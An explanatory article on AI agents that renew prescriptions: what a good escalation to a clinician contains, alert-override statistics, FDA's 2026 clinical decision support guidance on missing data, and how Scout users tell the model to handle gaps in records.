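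The veteran's case is harder because his entries are recent and complete. After VA's warning on 31 March 2023, his visits to a new-system site would have been reason enough to open the viewer. Before that date, nobody had reported a fault. The best clue then would have been that atorvastatin appeared twice, but duplicates are common, and software might well have ignored it. An agent would have found the warfarin without needing a clue if it always compared a copied list with the original before ordering a drug with serious interactions.

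### What an escalation should contain

A doctor who receives only "please review this renewal" has to repeat most of the agent's work. A usable escalation names one recipient and the missing fact, shows the evidence, and specifies a deadline and what will happen if nobody answers. For the lisinopril patient it might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Recipient | The doctor on duty for renewals on 12 March, by name |
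| Missing fact | Should she continue the hospital's amlodipine, and at what dose? |
| Evidence seen | Clinic list: lisinopril 10 mg, active. Patient on 12 March: the box says amlodipine 5 mg, and her tongue swelled on 3 March. Allergy list: blank. Hospital letter: not received |
| Deadline | 5 pm on 13 March, because her last tablet is for 16 March |
| If nobody answers | Call a second named doctor, tell the patient whom to contact, and send no lisinopril |

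Escalating a case to one named person makes it harder for everyone to leave it to someone else. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. When clinicians explained in their own words why they had overridden the alert, one common reason was that another physician was responsible. The person named also needs access to the missing information, which Utah's reviewers didn't have.

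The evidence in an escalation should quote the record exactly. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary in Scout found that the model sometimes misread doses described in words and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only people who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the mistake. Yeh and colleagues report that the developers told the model to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses. If a patient takes 10 mg of prednisone in the morning and 5 mg in the evening, the escalation should include both doses as written.

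A deadline should depend on when the patient could come to harm, not on how busy the clinic is. In the kidney study, clinicians chose "remind me next visit" for 182 of 1,243 alerts. Waiting until the next visit may be fine for a long-standing blood-pressure problem, but it doesn't help someone whose tablets run out on Monday.

The fallback depends on the drug. Sending nothing is safe for lisinopril here but could be dangerous for prednisone. For some drugs, a clinic could approve in advance a few days' supply to last while the agent tries to reach a doctor. The agent should never treat silence as approval, because it may mean that nobody has read the message.

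### How often clinicians override alerts

Even a well-written escalation can fail if the doctor receives too many. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. It also describes a medical center where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which later proved clinically insignificant, leaving about four that mattered. The center redesigned the system and cut alerts by 75%, to about 12 per admission. If the redesign kept all four important alerts, their share would have risen from one in twelve to one in three.

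*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains how false alerts can harm patients. After seeing enough of them, clinicians override alerts out of habit, including those that could have prevented harm.

But an override isn't always a mistake. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them break down certain painkillers more slowly. Clinicians overrode 882 of them, or 37%. The rate was 4% in emergency departments and 57% in rheumatology. Most overrides involved patients who had taken this kind of painkiller before. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for those patients and, judging from the remaining figures, about 4% for everyone else. Many clinicians may have decided that a patient who had tolerated the drug could take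 it again. Faulty alerts also cause overrides. At the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues found an alert for emergency staff that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record.

How strongly the software insists seems to make a large difference. A specialty hospital sorted its prescription alerts into three levels, as *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes:

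| Level | Flagged prescriptions | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The levels also reflect how serious the problem was, so the difference isn't due only to how the alerts worked. Still, a reminder that stops 1% of prescriptions is almost useless as a safeguard. A note such as "allergy status not confirmed" may have about as little effect if an agent attaches it to an order and sends the order anyway.

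These studies concern alerts that interrupt a clinician. An agent's escalation differs because nothing happens until the clinician decides, but the workload could be similar. At Utah's escalation rate of 28%, a clinic with 200 requests a day would have 56 to review, which would take nearly four hours at four minutes each.

When an agent escalates more cases, a doctor can end up catching fewer problems. In an invented example, a doctor reviews 10 cases a day, 5 of which have real problems, and catches 90% of those, or 4.5 on average. The agent then becomes more cautious and sends 60 cases a day, 7 of which have real problems. The tired doctor now catches only half of those, or 3.5 on average. A clinic should therefore measure how well its reviewers do at different workloads before it lowers the agent's threshold for escalation. The agent can also reduce the doctor's workload by asking patients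 first, because their answers will settle some cases.

### What FDA's guidance says about missing data

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) deals with this problem in software that advises clinicians. It is nonbinding guidance on which programs count as medical devices. By law, a program is not a device if it meets four criteria. Roughly, it must not analyze medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support a clinician's decision without directing it, and must let the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation.

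FDA recommends that a program's output show relevant facts about the patient along with what is unknown, such as "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". In one example, a program that suggests treatments for advanced kidney disease indicates whether any information it expected from the patient's record was missing. In another, a program that counts lung patients' steps points out the days with no data. FDA also wants the most important information to come first, so that clinicians aren't overloaded.

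The guidance also covers outdated reference material. Programs that recommend drugs should keep the information they rely on up to date, display its source prominently and give users a way to get the latest version. Clinical guidelines should appear with a date or version number.

This would help with a blank weight field or an old renewal protocol. It would help less with the lisinopril entry, because that entry wasn't missing or corrupted and wouldn't have looked unexpected. FDA relies on the clinician to notice a gap and decide what to do. It doesn't set a maximum age for patient data or require a program to stop when a value is missing.

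That approach needs a clinician with enough time. FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. People may follow bad advice, or fail to act because the computer didn't prompt them, and both are more likely under time pressure. FDA therefore considers programs for urgent decisions to fail the criterion on independent review. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained in an FDA webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that the agency now considers urgency only under this criterion, no longer under the one on supporting decisions.

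An agent that renews prescriptions without a clinician would probably not qualify for the exemption, because it replaces the clinician's judgment. Programs that advise patients directly don't qualify either. The recommendation to show what is missing is useful for such agents only if the software can act on the gap, since there may be no one to read about it.

### How often clinicians say what to do about missing information

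Users could also tell an agent how to handle gaps, but the records from Duke suggest that most don't. Between September 2025 and August 2026, 2,635 people gave Scout 80,465 tasks, such as summarizing a patient's history or filling in a form. Yeh and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to label the instructions, and it labeled 12,164 tasks (15.1%) as specifying what to do if information was missing.

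The figure is approximate because nobody measured how accurate the labels were. It also counts tasks rather than people, so one saved instruction that a doctor used for 100 patients counts 100 times. Some tasks, such as listing a patient's operations, are clear enough without such an instruction.

The instructions can also create problems. One user wanted "N/A" in any questionnaire field Scout couldn't fill, and another wanted such fields left blank. Both leave a later reader with the same ambiguity as a blank allergy list. Another user told Scout to leave out cancer and organ transplants if the patient had neither, so a summary that doesn't mention cancer could mean the patient never had it or the search missed it. A better instruction was to return "Unknown" for anything unavailable.

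Scout only reports what it finds, and a clinician can follow its citations back to the record. An agent that reads one of these summaries and prescribes may have no such safeguard. The software should therefore distinguish by default between "recorded as none", "searched and found nothing" and "not searched", and keep that distinction in the summaries it passes on.
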